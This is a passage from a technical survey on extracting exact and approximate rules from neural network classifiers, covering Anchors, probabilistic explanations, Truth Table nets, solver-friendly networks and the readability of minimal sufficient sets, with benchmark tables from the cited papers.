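| Congressional voting | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |

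A tree and a network can have similar accuracy and still disagree on many examples. On the promoter task, the tree is only three percentage points less accurate than the network, but they disagree on 14.3% of examples. Since there are only two labels, one of them must be right whenever they disagree. Only the network is right on nearly 9% of all examples, and only the tree is right on just under 6%. For heart disease, a fidelity of 94.1% means that the tree labels about 18 of the 303 patients differently from the network.

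*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) reported fidelity between 89.1% and 96.8% on six tasks, using larger trees and at least 10,000 examples per decision. Craven measured fidelity on held-out data so that each kind of input would count as often as it occurs in practice. This is more informative for users than an error rate over random combinations of values, but it reveals almost nothing about inputs that are rare in the data.

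### Explaining one decision with a rule that usually holds

Anchors applies the same idea to individual decisions. An anchor is a set of conditions that the input meets and that almost always lead to the same label. In symbols, a rule r for an input x must satisfy

Pr[f(z) = f(x)] ≥ τ,

where f is the network, z is a randomly altered version of x that still meets the conditions in r, and τ is a threshold such as 95%. The original method in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) searches for the shortest such rule. The later version, as *MAnchors* (2025) describes it, searches for the one that covers the most inputs. Both estimate the probability by sampling, so there is also a small chance that the rule falls short of the threshold.

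A probabilistic sufficient set is defined in a similar way, but the free features usually take all their possible values with equal probability. A set S qualifies for a threshold T if

Pr[f(x′) = f(x) | x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every i in S] ≥ T.

*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) points out that this is the ordinary definition of a sufficient set when T = 1 and the domain is finite.

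The deletion loop can fail to find a minimal set when a rule only has to hold for most inputs. Suppose features A and B are whole numbers from 0 to 9, and a classifier outputs "no" when exactly one of them is 9 and "yes" otherwise. A network with three ReLUs can compute this. The classifier labels the input A = 9, B = 9 "yes".

| Features held at 9 | Share of inputs labelled "yes" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 100% |
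| A only | 10% |
| B only | 10% |
| Neither | 82% |

Dropping one of two features, A and B, lowers the reliability from 100% to 10%, and dropping the other as well raises it to 82%. At a threshold of 80%, the deletion loop can't drop either feature on its own, so it returns both. But the set with neither feature also meets the threshold, so the result isn't minimal.

Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, settle for sets of features from which no single feature can be dropped. Earlier experiments with decision trees suggest that this compromise often makes little difference, since 99.8% of such sets were truly minimal. The order in which features are tested still affects the size of the set. In one of their examples, with a threshold of 70%, one order gives two features when one would have been enough.

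Estimating a rule's reliability takes many more samples than finding an exception. Izza and colleagues use the bound

N ≥ (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ),

which gives 18,445 samples for an estimate within one percentage point at 95% confidence. That is 50 times the 369 inputs needed for the first equivalence query with the same settings.

For binarised networks that distinguish between two handwritten digits, they required 99% reliability and used a program that approximately counts the inputs with each label. For a network that tells 0 from 8, the average explanation shrank from 28.8 pixels to 10.1 when exactness was dropped. Across seven such networks, the probabilistic explanations had 35% to 65% as many pixels as the exact ones. But they took 28 to 345 seconds each on average, compared with about half a second for the exact ones.

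The 99% is a share of all possible black-and-white settings of the free pixels, and nearly all of these look like random noise. A rule can therefore hold for 99% of them and still fail for many real handwritten digits that match the ten fixed pixels.

### How often do heuristic explanations have exceptions?

The original definition of an anchor is stronger than what the Anchors algorithm can guarantee. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) quotes that definition, which describes an anchor as a rule for which changes to the other features "do not matter". Taken literally, this defines a sufficient set, so a verifier can check whether an anchor meets it.

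In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) ran such checks on boosted trees, classifiers that add up the scores of many small decision trees. They tested explanations from Anchors and from LIME, which fits a simple model around one input to estimate how much each feature matters. The user must choose how many features LIME returns, so they used the size of a minimal sufficient set.

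| Dataset | Anchors explanations with an exception | LIME explanations with an exception | Average size, Anchors | Average size, minimal sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

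Anchors explanations are short partly because they leave out features the decision depends on. In the German credit data, an anchor had 2.2 features on average, while a minimal sufficient set had 9.

The exceptions can be ordinary inputs. In a small example with animals, Anchors gave the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins" for why a pit viper was classified as a reptile. The same dataset contains a toad that meets all four conditions, but the classifier labels it an amphibian. The classifier's formula doesn't use hair or teeth. The corrected rule has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

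These percentages count explanations with at least one exception anywhere in the domain. An explanation that fails for one input in a billion counts the same as one that fails for half of them, and Anchors is only designed to keep exceptions below a chosen rate. The table therefore refutes the claim that the other features don't matter, but it doesn't show how often a user would see an explanation fail.

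*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022), a later audit, addresses part of this problem by using relationships found in the data to exclude impossible inputs, such as a person whose recorded details contradict each other. The classifiers it audits include binarised neural networks. With these inputs excluded, SHAP, which divides a classifier's output among its features, was correct for more than 80% of decisions on most of the datasets. Anchors was correct for more than 60% and LIME for more than 40%. Some exceptions found by audits of the whole domain are therefore inputs that could never occur, but many explanations still fail when those inputs are excluded. Most of the correct explanations also contained unnecessary features.

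### Finding rules in data and then proving them

Sampling can also produce candidate rules for a verifier to prove. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that does this for rules about neurons inside a network. It runs the network on training data, records the activations in one layer, and trains a decision tree to predict the network's behaviour from them. Each path through the tree that leads to only one outcome becomes a candidate rule, such as "if neurons 3 and 7 are active and neuron 5 is inactive, the label is 2". The tool then tests these rules on new data and sends the rule that covers the most training examples to the verifier Marabou.

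Marabou took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the label 5 on a digit recogniser. The rule covered 4,332 training images, but its conditions apply to the final layer, which has one neuron for each of the ten digits, so it nearly restates how the network picks its answer. A rule for the label 2 used an earlier layer and was harder to prove. After 20 minutes, Marabou had ruled out the labels 4 to 9 but had timed out on 0, 1 and 3. All the training images that matched this rule were correctly classified as 2, compared with 94.66% of the matching test images.

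Even a completed proof doesn't cover every input that matches the rule. The verifier considers only inputs and activations within the ranges found among the matching training images. If the first attempt fails, the tool restricts the activations to those of a single image. If that fails too, it also restricts the input to that image. This last attempt is certain to succeed, but it proves only that the network gives this image the label it was already known to have. A reported proof is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which region it covers.

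Rules about neurons can be unreliable when they haven't been proved. Gopinath and colleagues also searched for rules that predict when CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, classifies cars and trucks correctly. They had 263,168 activations per image but only 497 images, so some patterns were likely to fit by chance. Their rule for correct classifications was right for all matching training images but only 67% of matching test images. For the rule that predicted errors, the figure fell from 100% to 36%.

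### When rare exceptions matter

Tolerating exceptions can be reasonable. If future inputs resemble the test inputs, a rule with a 1% error rate on the test inputs will mislead users about 1% of the time, which may be much less often than the network itself is wrong. *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries* adds that exact rules are rarely useful for real data, because special cases can produce artificial rules. An approximate rule with three conditions may also be more useful to a person than an exact one with forty.

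This defence fails if someone chooses inputs to cause an error, because a single exception is enough and can be used repeatedly. For the cross-site scripting classifier described earlier, a rule that correctly identifies benign text 99.9% of the time could still let through every attack by someone who has found one of its gaps. Random tests can put an upper bound on how common such gaps are, but they don't measure how hard the gaps are to find. Failed proofs can even help to find them, since they produce counterexamples that Gopinath and colleagues describe as potential adversarial inputs.

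A change in the population is less extreme, and its effect can be bounded if the change is limited. Suppose a rule about a clinical risk model fails for 1% of patients at one hospital, and all of them have a kidney condition that affects 2% of the hospital's patients. The rule then fails for half of the patients with the condition. At a kidney clinic where 40% of patients have it, the rule would fail for 20% of patients if it still failed for half of those with the condition. More generally, if no input becomes more than k times as common, the error rate can grow by a factor of at most k, which is 20 in this example. If the new population includes inputs that could never have appeared in the original sample, there is no such limit, and the rule could be wrong for all of them.

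The same calculation shows why uniform sampling is a poor basis for claims about real inputs. Actual patients or handwritten digits are a tiny share of all possible combinations of values, so k can be extremely large. A 1% error rate over all combinations is then almost no guide to the error rate in practice. Sampling from real data gives a more relevant figure, but only while new inputs come from a similar source.

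## Can a network be trained so that its exact rules are cheap to find?

Sampling reduces the computation needed to find rules but weakens their guarantee. Someone who has not yet trained the network can instead design it so that its exact rules are easier to extract or prove. Researchers have limited how many inputs each unit reads, trained networks to suit a particular kind of solver, and made networks output explanations along with their labels. The loss in accuracy ranges from zero to more than ten points, and some of the resulting rules are exact only for a simplified copy of the network.

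### Units small enough to tabulate

Truth Table nets consist of units with at most nine binary inputs and one binary output, so a truth table for one unit has at most 2⁹ = 512 rows, whereas a table for a whole network with 100 binary features would have about 10³⁰. A unit can contain hidden neurons with arbitrary weights, because its table records only inputs and outputs. *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables* (Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, 2023) introduced TT-rules, a method that tabulates every unit and simplifies the tables with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm.

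Their worked example is a unit with four inputs that outputs 1 for only one of the 16 possible combinations, 0001. The network slides this unit along the list of features, much as an image network slides a filter across a picture. If the features are "male", "went to university", "married", "born in the US" and "born in the UK", the unit reads the first four and then the last four. One table therefore gives two rules:

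- born in the US, not male, did not go to university and not married
- born in the UK, not born in the US, did not go to university and not married.

Nobody is born in both countries, so that combination can be a "don't care" row in the table. The second rule then no longer needs the condition "not born in the US".

A final layer gives each rule a weight and adds up the weights of the rules that an input satisfies. The rules describe the units exactly, but they are not yet decision rules for the network. In a small network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, having more than 11 years of education adds one point, but this doesn't guarantee the label "over $50,000" because other rules can subtract points. Finding a minimal sufficient set for a decision still requires searching combinations of rules.

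The table below shows accuracy and the number of rules on the COMPAS (reoffending), Adult (income) and HELOC (home loans) datasets. The generalised linear rule model also adds up weighted rules, but learns them from the data without a neural network.

| Method | COMPAS | Adult | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TT-rules, large | 68.7%, 42 rules | 85.1%, 288 rules | 73.3%, 807 rules |
| TT-rules, small | 66.4%, 13 rules | 84.2%, 130 rules | 72.7%, 82 rules |
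| Decision tree | 67.3%, 78 rules | 83.7%, 398 rules | 70.9%, 70 rules |
| Generalised linear rule model | 68.5%, 16 rules | 85.2%, 16 rules | 73.2%, 104 rules |

The restriction to small units reduced accuracy only slightly on these tasks. Benamira and colleagues also compared the large version with ordinary deep networks by AUC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. TT-rules scored 0.742 on COMPAS, compared with 0.732 for the deep networks, and 0.906 on Adult, compared with 0.902. Both scored 0.800 on HELOC. On a hospital dataset about diabetes, TT-rules had an accuracy of 58.4%, about two points lower than the deep networks.

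However, many of the rules are long. The 807 rules for HELOC have a total size of about 104,000, compared with 104 for the generalised linear rule model. To shorten the list, the program merges units whose tables are nearly identical or nearly opposite. This changes some of the network's outputs, so the shortened rules are not exact for the original network. On Adult, merging lowered a small network's accuracy from 84.6% to 84.2%.

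### Letting training choose the inputs

A sliding unit can combine only features that are close together in the list. Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin (2026), in *TT-Sparse*, remove this limit. Each of their units has a score for every feature and reads only the k features with the highest scores. The difficulty is that a small change in a score usually leaves the selection the same, which gives the training algorithm no direction for improvement. TT-Sparse therefore uses the strict selection to compute the unit's output, but a smooth version to update the scores. The smooth version gives feature i the weight

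πᵢ = σ(sᵢ/τ + c),

where sᵢ is the feature's score, σ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1, and c is the number that makes the weights add up to k. The smaller τ is, the closer the weights are to the strict selection.

A unit with six inputs has a table of 64 rows. On average, such a table simplified to 5.7 patterns with 19 conditions in total. Soegeng and colleagues reduced this to 2.8 patterns and 7 conditions by treating every input combination missing from the training data as "don't care".

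This step is riskier than excluding impossible combinations. A combination missing from a few hundred patient records may well occur in the next patient, and the rules may then disagree with the trained network. Using the simplified rules as the classifier avoids the disagreement, but that patient's label may then depend on which choice happened to make the formula shorter.

Soegeng and colleagues compared TT-Sparse with TabM, a leading unrestricted network for tabular data. The table shows six of their 14 datasets with two labels.

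| Dataset | TT-Sparse AUC | Conditions in the rules | TabM AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.931 | 11 | 0.924 |
| COMPAS | 0.730 | 9 | 0.731 |
| Income | 0.915 | 152 | 0.923 |
| Electricity | 0.882 | 99 | 0.967 |
| Forest cover | 0.855 | 194 | 0.980 |
| Jungle chess | 0.892 | 262 | 0.997 |

The loss in accuracy clearly depends on the task. Even where TT-Sparse does well, its rules may be too long to follow. Soegeng and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can't understand rule sets with more than about 50 conditions, and TT-Sparse exceeded that on ten of the 14 datasets. All three authors are affiliated with Implicant, a company that uses TT-Sparse commercially.

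### Networks that suit a solver

Logic gate networks have even smaller units. Each unit reads two binary inputs, and training selects one of the 16 possible functions of those inputs, such as "and" or "exactly one". A SAT solver can work with these functions directly.

In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on five tabular tasks. For each network, they searched for the lowest confidence level above which changing only a person's gender or ethnicity could never change the label. The solver finished within eight hours for every network except those with more than 100 gates per layer trained on German credit data, which had 16 features where the other datasets had seven to nine. Each two-input gate has a trivial truth table, but a network of them can still represent any 3-SAT formula, so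 the worst case remains as hard as before.

Binarised networks also translate directly into logic, but each neuron usually takes every output of the previous layer as input. *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) changes the training in two ways. The first sets near-zero weights to exactly zero, which removes inputs from each neuron. The second adds a term to the training objective that favours neurons whose output stays the same throughout the allowed range of inputs, so the solver can replace those neurons with constants.

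For a digit recogniser, the first change cut the number of non-zero weights from 623,000 to 32,000 and accuracy from 96.5% to 96.4%. Adding the second change lowered accuracy to 95.9%. On two other image datasets, every modified network was more accurate than the original.

The solver had to determine whether small changes to an image could alter its label, which the deletion loop also checks at each step. It ran out of time or memory on most of these questions for the original networks. For the modified networks, it answered at least 95% of them within 100 seconds in all but one test setting.

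Making proofs easier can make a network less robust, though. In one comparison on 100 MNIST images, a small change could alter the label of 13 images without a reward for constant neurons and 43 with it. The rule for each of these images must fix at least one pixel, so making proofs faster may also increase the number of images that need such a rule.

Certified training aims to make a network provably robust. It reduces the error on each training image, as ordinary training does, but it also calculates bounds on the network's outputs for all images within epsilon of that image and reduces the worst error those bounds allow. The resulting networks tend to have tighter bounds, so a verifier needs to split the problem into fewer cases.

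Narodytska and colleagues point out that the designer must choose the property in advance, that accuracy can fall significantly, and that the bounds may be too loose to certify a robust image. The training is also limited as an aid to explanation, because where it succeeds, no feature needs fixing, and features appear in the rule only at larger values of epsilon, for which the training gave no guarantee. Such training does not make large networks easy to explain either, as the seven-hour runs on the network with 230,000 activations showed.

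### Networks that output their own explanation

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, leave the units alone and change what the network outputs. In sufficient subset training, the network produces a label and a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. The features with a number of at least 0.5 form its proposed sufficient set. During training, the network processes each input twice, first in full and then with the features outside the proposed set changed. Training minimises

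L = L_pred + λL_faith + ξL_card.

The first term penalises wrong labels. The second penalises the network if its label for the changed input differs from its original label. The third is the sum of the numbers for all the features, so it favours small sets. The constants λ and ξ set the weights of the second and third terms.

The kind of sufficiency depends on how the features outside the set change. They can take a fixed value such as black, random values, or values that an attack algorithm chooses to try to change the label. The results below are for the attack, which could change each pixel by up to 0.12.

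| Images | Pixels in the set | Sets that survived the attack | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 points |
| ImageNet | 0.46% | 80.9% | −4.7 points |

Sufficient subset training takes at least twice as much computation as ordinary training, but each explanation then takes 0.0001 seconds or less. Anchors needed between 0.1 and 119 seconds per image on ordinary networks. On ImageNet, the sets Anchors found survived more often, 88.9% of the time, but they contained 20% of the pixels. On two language tasks, sufficient subset training reduced accuracy by less than one point, but its sets contained between 29% and 54% of the text.

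The method encourages sufficiency but doesn't prove it, because an attack can miss exceptions. In the MNIST test, 97.5% of Anchors' sets also survived the attack. When a verifier checked Anchors' sets for a different digit recogniser, only 25% were sufficient, even though epsilon was just 1%. Missed exceptions may not explain the whole gap, since the networks differ, but even a 99% survival rate doesn't prove that the sets are sufficient.

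A proposed set could still save many verifier calls. On MNIST, 1.4% of the image is about 11 pixels. One call would check whether these pixels are sufficient, and if they are, 11 more would reduce them to a minimal set. The ordinary deletion loop needs 784 calls.

The training also changes the explanation. When the other pixels took random values, the average MNIST set shrank to about five pixels, and the label stayed the same 99% of the time. A person could hardly recognise a digit from five pixels surrounded by noise. The network has presumably learned to rely on a few positions as markers, which an ordinary digit recogniser might not do.

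### Rebuilding a clinical classifier from rules

A trained network can also be used to build a new classifier made of rules. *From MLPs to Logic* (Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, July 2026) describes a pipeline that trains an ordinary network on patient data, fits a decision tree to the network's predictions, and turns each path through the tree into a rule. The pipeline then removes rules that contribute little and builds a new network that computes only the remaining ones.

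| | Breast cancer | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 94% | 77% |
| All extracted rules | 89% (14 rules) | 72% (31 rules) |
| Selected rules | 92% (4 rules) | 73% (8 rules) |

The breast cancer data cover 569 cases with 30 numerical features. To find out which rules mattered, Alsowail and colleagues removed them one, two and three at a time. Removing one particular rule lowered accuracy from 89% to 36%, while removing some others raised it.

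The rules are exact for the rebuilt classifier, but not for the original network. The paper's introduction calls the translation exact, but Alsowail and colleagues later explain that the tree only approximates the network. The accuracy figures allow for considerable disagreement between the tree and the network. Classifiers that are right on 94% and 92% of the same cases could disagree on between 2% and 14% of them. For diabetes, the range is 4% to 50%.

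The 92% accuracy may also be an overestimate. Every accuracy in the single-rule removal experiments corresponds to a whole number of patients out of 171, which is 30% of the 569 cases. This suggests that Alsowail and colleagues chose the rules using the same test cases on which they measured the final accuracy.

### Why not train a rule model directly?

Alsowail and colleagues don't report how well a decision tree would do if trained on the patients' diagnoses instead of the network's predictions. If it did equally well, the network would be unnecessary. Cynthia Rudin argued more generally in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should, where possible, use models that are interpretable from the start.

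The TT-rules results support this view. On the Adult dataset, the generalised linear rule model was as accurate with 16 rules as TT-rules was with 288, and Benamira and colleagues acknowledge that the linear model offers a better trade-off. One simple TT-rules network reached 83.6% accuracy on the same data, while an ordinary decision tree of depth 10 reached 84.4%.

Other comparisons favour the networks. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data on all four of its original tasks. TT-Sparse had the highest AUC of the rule-based methods on most of its datasets. On COMPAS it scored 0.730 with nine conditions. RuleFit, which selects and weights rules from many trees, scored 0.727 with 31, and GOSDT, which searches for the best possible small tree, scored 0.677 with 13. These scores probably understate how well GOSDT's tree assigns labels, because AUC tends to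 be higher for finely graded scores and a tree with a few leaves can give only a few different scores. On a road safety dataset, the rule-list method Classy scored higher than TT-Sparse, 0.844 against 0.776, but used 1,348 conditions to TT-Sparse's 236.

Benamira and colleagues report that two direct rule learners, the generalised linear rule model and RIPPER, failed on genetic datasets with more than 20,000 features. TT-rules could handle these datasets, but for one of them it produced 9,472 rules and was barely more accurate than a linear model (83.48% against 83.33%).

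After extraction, a Truth Table net is a rule model. For tabular data, the choice is therefore largely between ways of learning rules, and the evidence doesn't show that training a network first is generally better. Extracting rules from an unrestricted network is most justified when that network is much more accurate than any rule model, as TabM was on the jungle chess data, or when an organisation already uses it. A separately trained tree may be a good replacement for such a network, but it can't be used to explain the network's decisions.

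### When every decision has a short explanation

A rule model isn't automatically easy to explain either. Consider a rule list that outputs "yes" if x₁ = 1, otherwise "yes" if x₂ = 1, and so on up to x₂₀, and "no" if none holds. Each "yes" can be explained by one feature. A "no" requires all 20 features to be 0, so its only minimal sufficient set contains all of them.

In *Interpretable DNFs*, Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025) call a classifier interpretable only if the values of at most k features are enough to guarantee each decision, for some small k. For binary features and two labels, they prove that a classifier meets this condition exactly when all its "yes" inputs can be described by patterns with at most k conditions each, and so can all its "no" inputs. A decision tree of depth k meets the condition because every path tests at most k features, but neural networks, linear classifiers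 and rule lists may not.

They also prove that at most kᵏ patterns are enough for each label. Every "yes" pattern must contradict every "no" pattern in some feature, since otherwise an input could match both. Any one "no" pattern has at most k conditions, so at least 1/k of the "yes" patterns must contradict the same condition in it, which means they share a condition themselves. Repeating this step within the group, up to k times, leaves at least 1/kᵏ of the original patterns, all sharing the same k conditions. No pattern has more than k conditions, so only one can be left, and there were at most kᵏ to begin with.

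For k = 3, the limit is 27 patterns, which can mention at most 81 features. So if every decision of a network with binary features and two labels has an exact explanation with at most three features, a list of 27 rules can replace the network without changing any label. If no such list exists, some decisions have no exact explanation that short, however the network was trained. The theorem covers the whole domain, so it leaves open whether a more complicated network could have short explanations for realistic inputs or for small changes to an input.

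Short explanations don't always require a shallow tree. The formula "a and b, or c and d" gives every decision a two-feature explanation, because a "no" needs only one false condition from each pair. The standard tree-learning program CART needed a tree of depth 4 to represent this formula.

Cooper and colleagues developed a family of formulas that includes this one and compared it with CART's trees on 11 datasets. They learned one formula for the "yes" inputs and another for the "no" inputs. With k = 3, the better formula for a medical dataset called Lymph was 87.1% accurate, compared with 79.9% for a tree of depth 3. With k = 5, the trees were much more accurate on some tasks, such as detecting forged banknotes, where the tree reached 98.3% and the better formula 90.3%. They built their formulas with a simple heuristic and expect a better search to improve them, so this gap may come from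 the learning method rather than the formulas themselves.

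## Do minimal sufficient sets explain a decision to a person?

A proof can show that a set of features forces a label, but not that the set helps anyone understand the decision. Four problems limit how well minimal sets explain decisions to people. A decision can have many minimal sets, the guarantee covers inputs that never occur, a rule about exact values applies to almost nobody, and a set of several hundred pixels is hard to read. Each problem has a partial remedy, which usually requires a longer rule, more computation or an extra assumption.

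### Choosing among many correct explanations

In the German credit data, the average decision had 59 minimal sufficient sets, and which one the deletion loop returns depends on the order in which it tests the features. Suppose a bank explains a rejection by the applicant's income and length of employment. The explanation can be exact and still mislead, because another minimal set may contain neither feature, and then the network would reject the applicant whatever their income and length of employment. A classifier may also give two inputs the same label for reasons that have nothing in common, as Darwiche and Hirth note.

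The bank could list every minimal set, but few applicants would read all 59. It could instead give a smallest set to keep the explanation short, but there may be several of that size, and each is no truer than a larger minimal set.

Counting how often each feature appears across all the minimal sufficient sets can hide the most influential feature. Consider a neuron with six binary inputs that outputs 1 when their weighted sum is at least 3. Input A has a weight of 3, and each of the others has a weight of 1. When all six inputs are 1, {A} is sufficient, and so are any three of the others. A therefore appears in only one of the 11 minimal sets (9%), while each of the others appears in six (55%). The smallest set contains only A, but it doesn't show that the output would still be 1 if A were 0.

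Another option is to report the necessary features, which appear in every minimal sufficient set, and the relevant features, which appear in at least one. Neither list depends on the testing order. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) studies how hard it is to determine whether a feature is necessary or relevant. Checking necessity takes one verifier call, which tests whether changing the feature alone can change the label. If it can't, the other features are sufficient without it, so the feature isn't necessary. Relevance is harder to check because a feature may matter only in combination with others.

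*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives an example with three features in which any sufficient set remains sufficient without the third, so no minimal sufficient set includes it. In the six-input neuron, however, every input is relevant and none is necessary, so these labels don't distinguish A from the other inputs.

### Inputs that never occur

As with the cross-site scripting rules, a sufficient set may need extra features only to cover impossible inputs. For example, a clinical classifier might have two yes-or-no features, diabetes and insulin treatment, and label a patient "high risk" if either is present. A patient with neither is "low risk", and the only minimal sufficient set for that decision contains both features. But if only people with diabetes receive insulin, "no diabetes" alone is enough, because it rules out insulin treatment.

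This is a clinical version of an abstract example in Cooper and Amgoud (2024). *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* shows that every minimal set for the whole domain contains a minimal set for the possible inputs, so each explanation either shrinks or stays the same. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) shows that an analysis that ignores constraints can miss some valid reasons altogether, as it misses "no diabetes" here.

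Constraints can also create misleading explanations. Suppose the classifier uses only the insulin feature and labels everyone without insulin treatment "low risk". If the constraints state that every patient treated with insulin has diabetes, then "no insulin" and "no diabetes" are each a minimal sufficient set for a patient with neither, although the classifier does not use the diabetes feature.

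A single decision can have an enormous number of minimal sufficient sets. For example, a patient record might contain 20 symptoms and a 21st feature that indicates whether at least ten of them are present, and the classifier might use only the 21st feature. If the analysis ignores how the features are related, a patient with all 20 symptoms has one minimal sufficient set, which contains just the 21st feature. If the analysis accounts for the relationship, every group of ten symptoms is also a minimal sufficient set, which adds 184,756 more.

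Cooper and Amgoud's remedy is to discard a sufficient set if another one covers all the same possible inputs and more. "No insulin" covers everyone without diabetes as well as people with diabetes who don't take insulin, so it replaces "no diabetes". In the symptom example, the 21st feature replaces all 184,756 groups. Comparing coverage makes explanations much harder to compute. Checking only a sample of inputs takes less computation, but then the explanations of different decisions may not be coherent with one another. The comparison also can't separate features that always match. If a record gives a patient's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, the Celsius and Fahrenheit explanations cover the same patients, so both remain even if the network uses only one.

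A rule that relies on constraints depends on a claim about patients as well as on the network. Hospitals sometimes give insulin to people without diabetes to lower dangerously high potassium. The first classifier would label such a patient "high risk", despite the proof that "no diabetes" guarantees "low risk". Anyone who publishes the rule should list the constraints and explain where they came from, especially if a program inferred them from past records.

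### Replacing exact values with ranges

Suppose a minimal sufficient set for a 54-year-old heart patient includes age. The rule then applies only to people who are 54. If the set also includes cholesterol and blood pressure, each fixed to the nearest unit, the rule may apply to no other patient.

*Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) replaces each fixed value in a minimal sufficient set with a set of values. It uses the greedy widening described earlier, which also works for features without a natural order, such as colours.

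In one of their examples, a list of rules predicts accident risk from a driver's age group and car colour. Adults are never a risk, while young adults and seniors are a risk if their car is red, blue, green or black. For a young adult with a red car, the minimal sufficient set contains both features, so the resulting rule covers only young adults with red cars. The inflated rule covers young adults and seniors with cars in any of the four colours, which is the complete condition for "risk".

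In an example with numerical features, a student's final score is the higher of the research project mark and a weighted average of the quiz (30%), exam (60%) and homework (10%) marks. All marks are out of 10, and a final score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student with 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for the homework and 8 for the project gets a B, and the quiz and project marks alone guarantee it. The inflated rule guarantees a B whenever the quiz mark is at most 6.6 and the project mark is from 7 to 8.8. These upper limits are slightly below the true ones, which are just under 6.67 and 9, because the search moved in steps of 0.2.

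Izza and colleagues tested the algorithm on random forests, which combine many decision trees, rather than on neural networks. On a heart disease dataset with 13 features, finding a minimal sufficient set took 0.07 seconds on average and finding an inflated explanation took 0.23 seconds. Trees compare each feature with a fixed list of thresholds, so the algorithm only has to try the intervals between them. The ends of each range are harder to find for a neural network, which has no such list.

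Ranges are easy to read, but they can't follow a sloping boundary. A network might have such a boundary if it labels older patients "high risk" at moderate cholesterol levels but younger ones only at high levels.

### Reading a rule off a proof

In SpEXplAIn, from the University of Lugano, a "space explanation" is any condition on the features that guarantees a label. Minimal sufficient sets and ranges are special cases. SpEXplAIn finds more general conditions by Craig interpolation.

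Suppose two groups of statements, P and Q, contradict each other. An interpolant is a statement that follows from P, contradicts Q, and mentions only variables that appear in both. SpEXplAIn puts the feature values of one input in P, and puts the network's arithmetic, the domain and the claim that the network gives a different label in Q. P and Q share only the feature variables, so the interpolant is a condition on the features. The original input meets this condition because the condition follows from P. Every other input in the domain that meets it gets the same label, because the condition contradicts Q.

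For example, the small ReLU network gives the label c₁ when the margin M = 6x₁ + 5x₃ − 4x₂ is at least 0. At the input (1, 1, 3), P implies that M is at least 17, while Q implies that M is below 0. "M is at least t" is therefore an interpolant for any threshold t from 0 to 17. The strongest condition (t = 17) covers the fewest inputs, and the weakest (t = 0) covers every input with the label c₁. In a larger network, the proof usually has to consider many cases, and the resulting formula can contain many inequalities.

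*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* compares the forms on a network that predicts whether a patient's risk of a heart attack is high or low. The network has 13 input features and one hidden layer of 50 neurons, and the data cover 303 patients. The table gives averages per patient.

| Form of explanation | Features not fixed to one value | Equations and inequalities | Solver calls | Time |
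|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient set | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 s |
| Ranges, starting from a minimal set | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 s |
| Space explanation | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 s |
| Space explanation, starting from the ranges | 100% | 63.5 | 1 | 2.53 s |

The minimal sets fix about eight of the 13 features at exact values, and the ranges fix about three. The space explanations fix none, but they average 51 inequalities, each of which can combine several features, and that is far too much for most readers. Kolárik and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between generality and readability.

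The forms also cover different inputs. When the researchers compared the space explanations with the ranges, neither kind of region contained the other. Starting the interpolation from the ranges guarantees a region that contains them, but it adds inequalities.

SpEXplAIn can shorten a formula by dropping inequalities that the proof doesn't need, which may also make the formula more general. Dropping as many as possible reduced the average from 51 inequalities to 6.4 but took about eight seconds per patient. The same step timed out on a network that predicts obesity levels, which has only 40 hidden neurons. Even six inequalities may be hard to read if each one contains a weighted sum of several medical measurements.

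### Pictures and summaries of long formulas

In *Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks*, Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues call the raw formulas "unreadable" and propose geometric summaries instead. One is the share of the feature space that a formula covers, estimated from random points. For the heart-risk network, the weakest conditions they tested covered 0.35% of the space on average, and the strongest covered 0.00077%. A minimal sufficient set that fixes even one continuous feature has zero volume.

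The figure of 0.35% is less small than it looks, because a box spanning 65% of the range of each of the 13 features would have about the same volume. But the volume includes combinations of feature values that no patient has, so it doesn't show how many patients a rule covers.

Another summary is the longest line segment inside the region. For one patient, the segment is "X₁ is between 0.3 and 1, and X₅ = −0.096X₁ + 0.24", where X₁ is age and X₅ is cholesterol, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This is much shorter than the original formula and still guarantees the label if the other features keep their values. But it requires cholesterol to have one exact value for each age, so it again covers almost nobody. The direction of the segment may not mean much either, because in four of the plotted examples the region was so nearly round that the longest segment was hardly longer than those in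 other directions.

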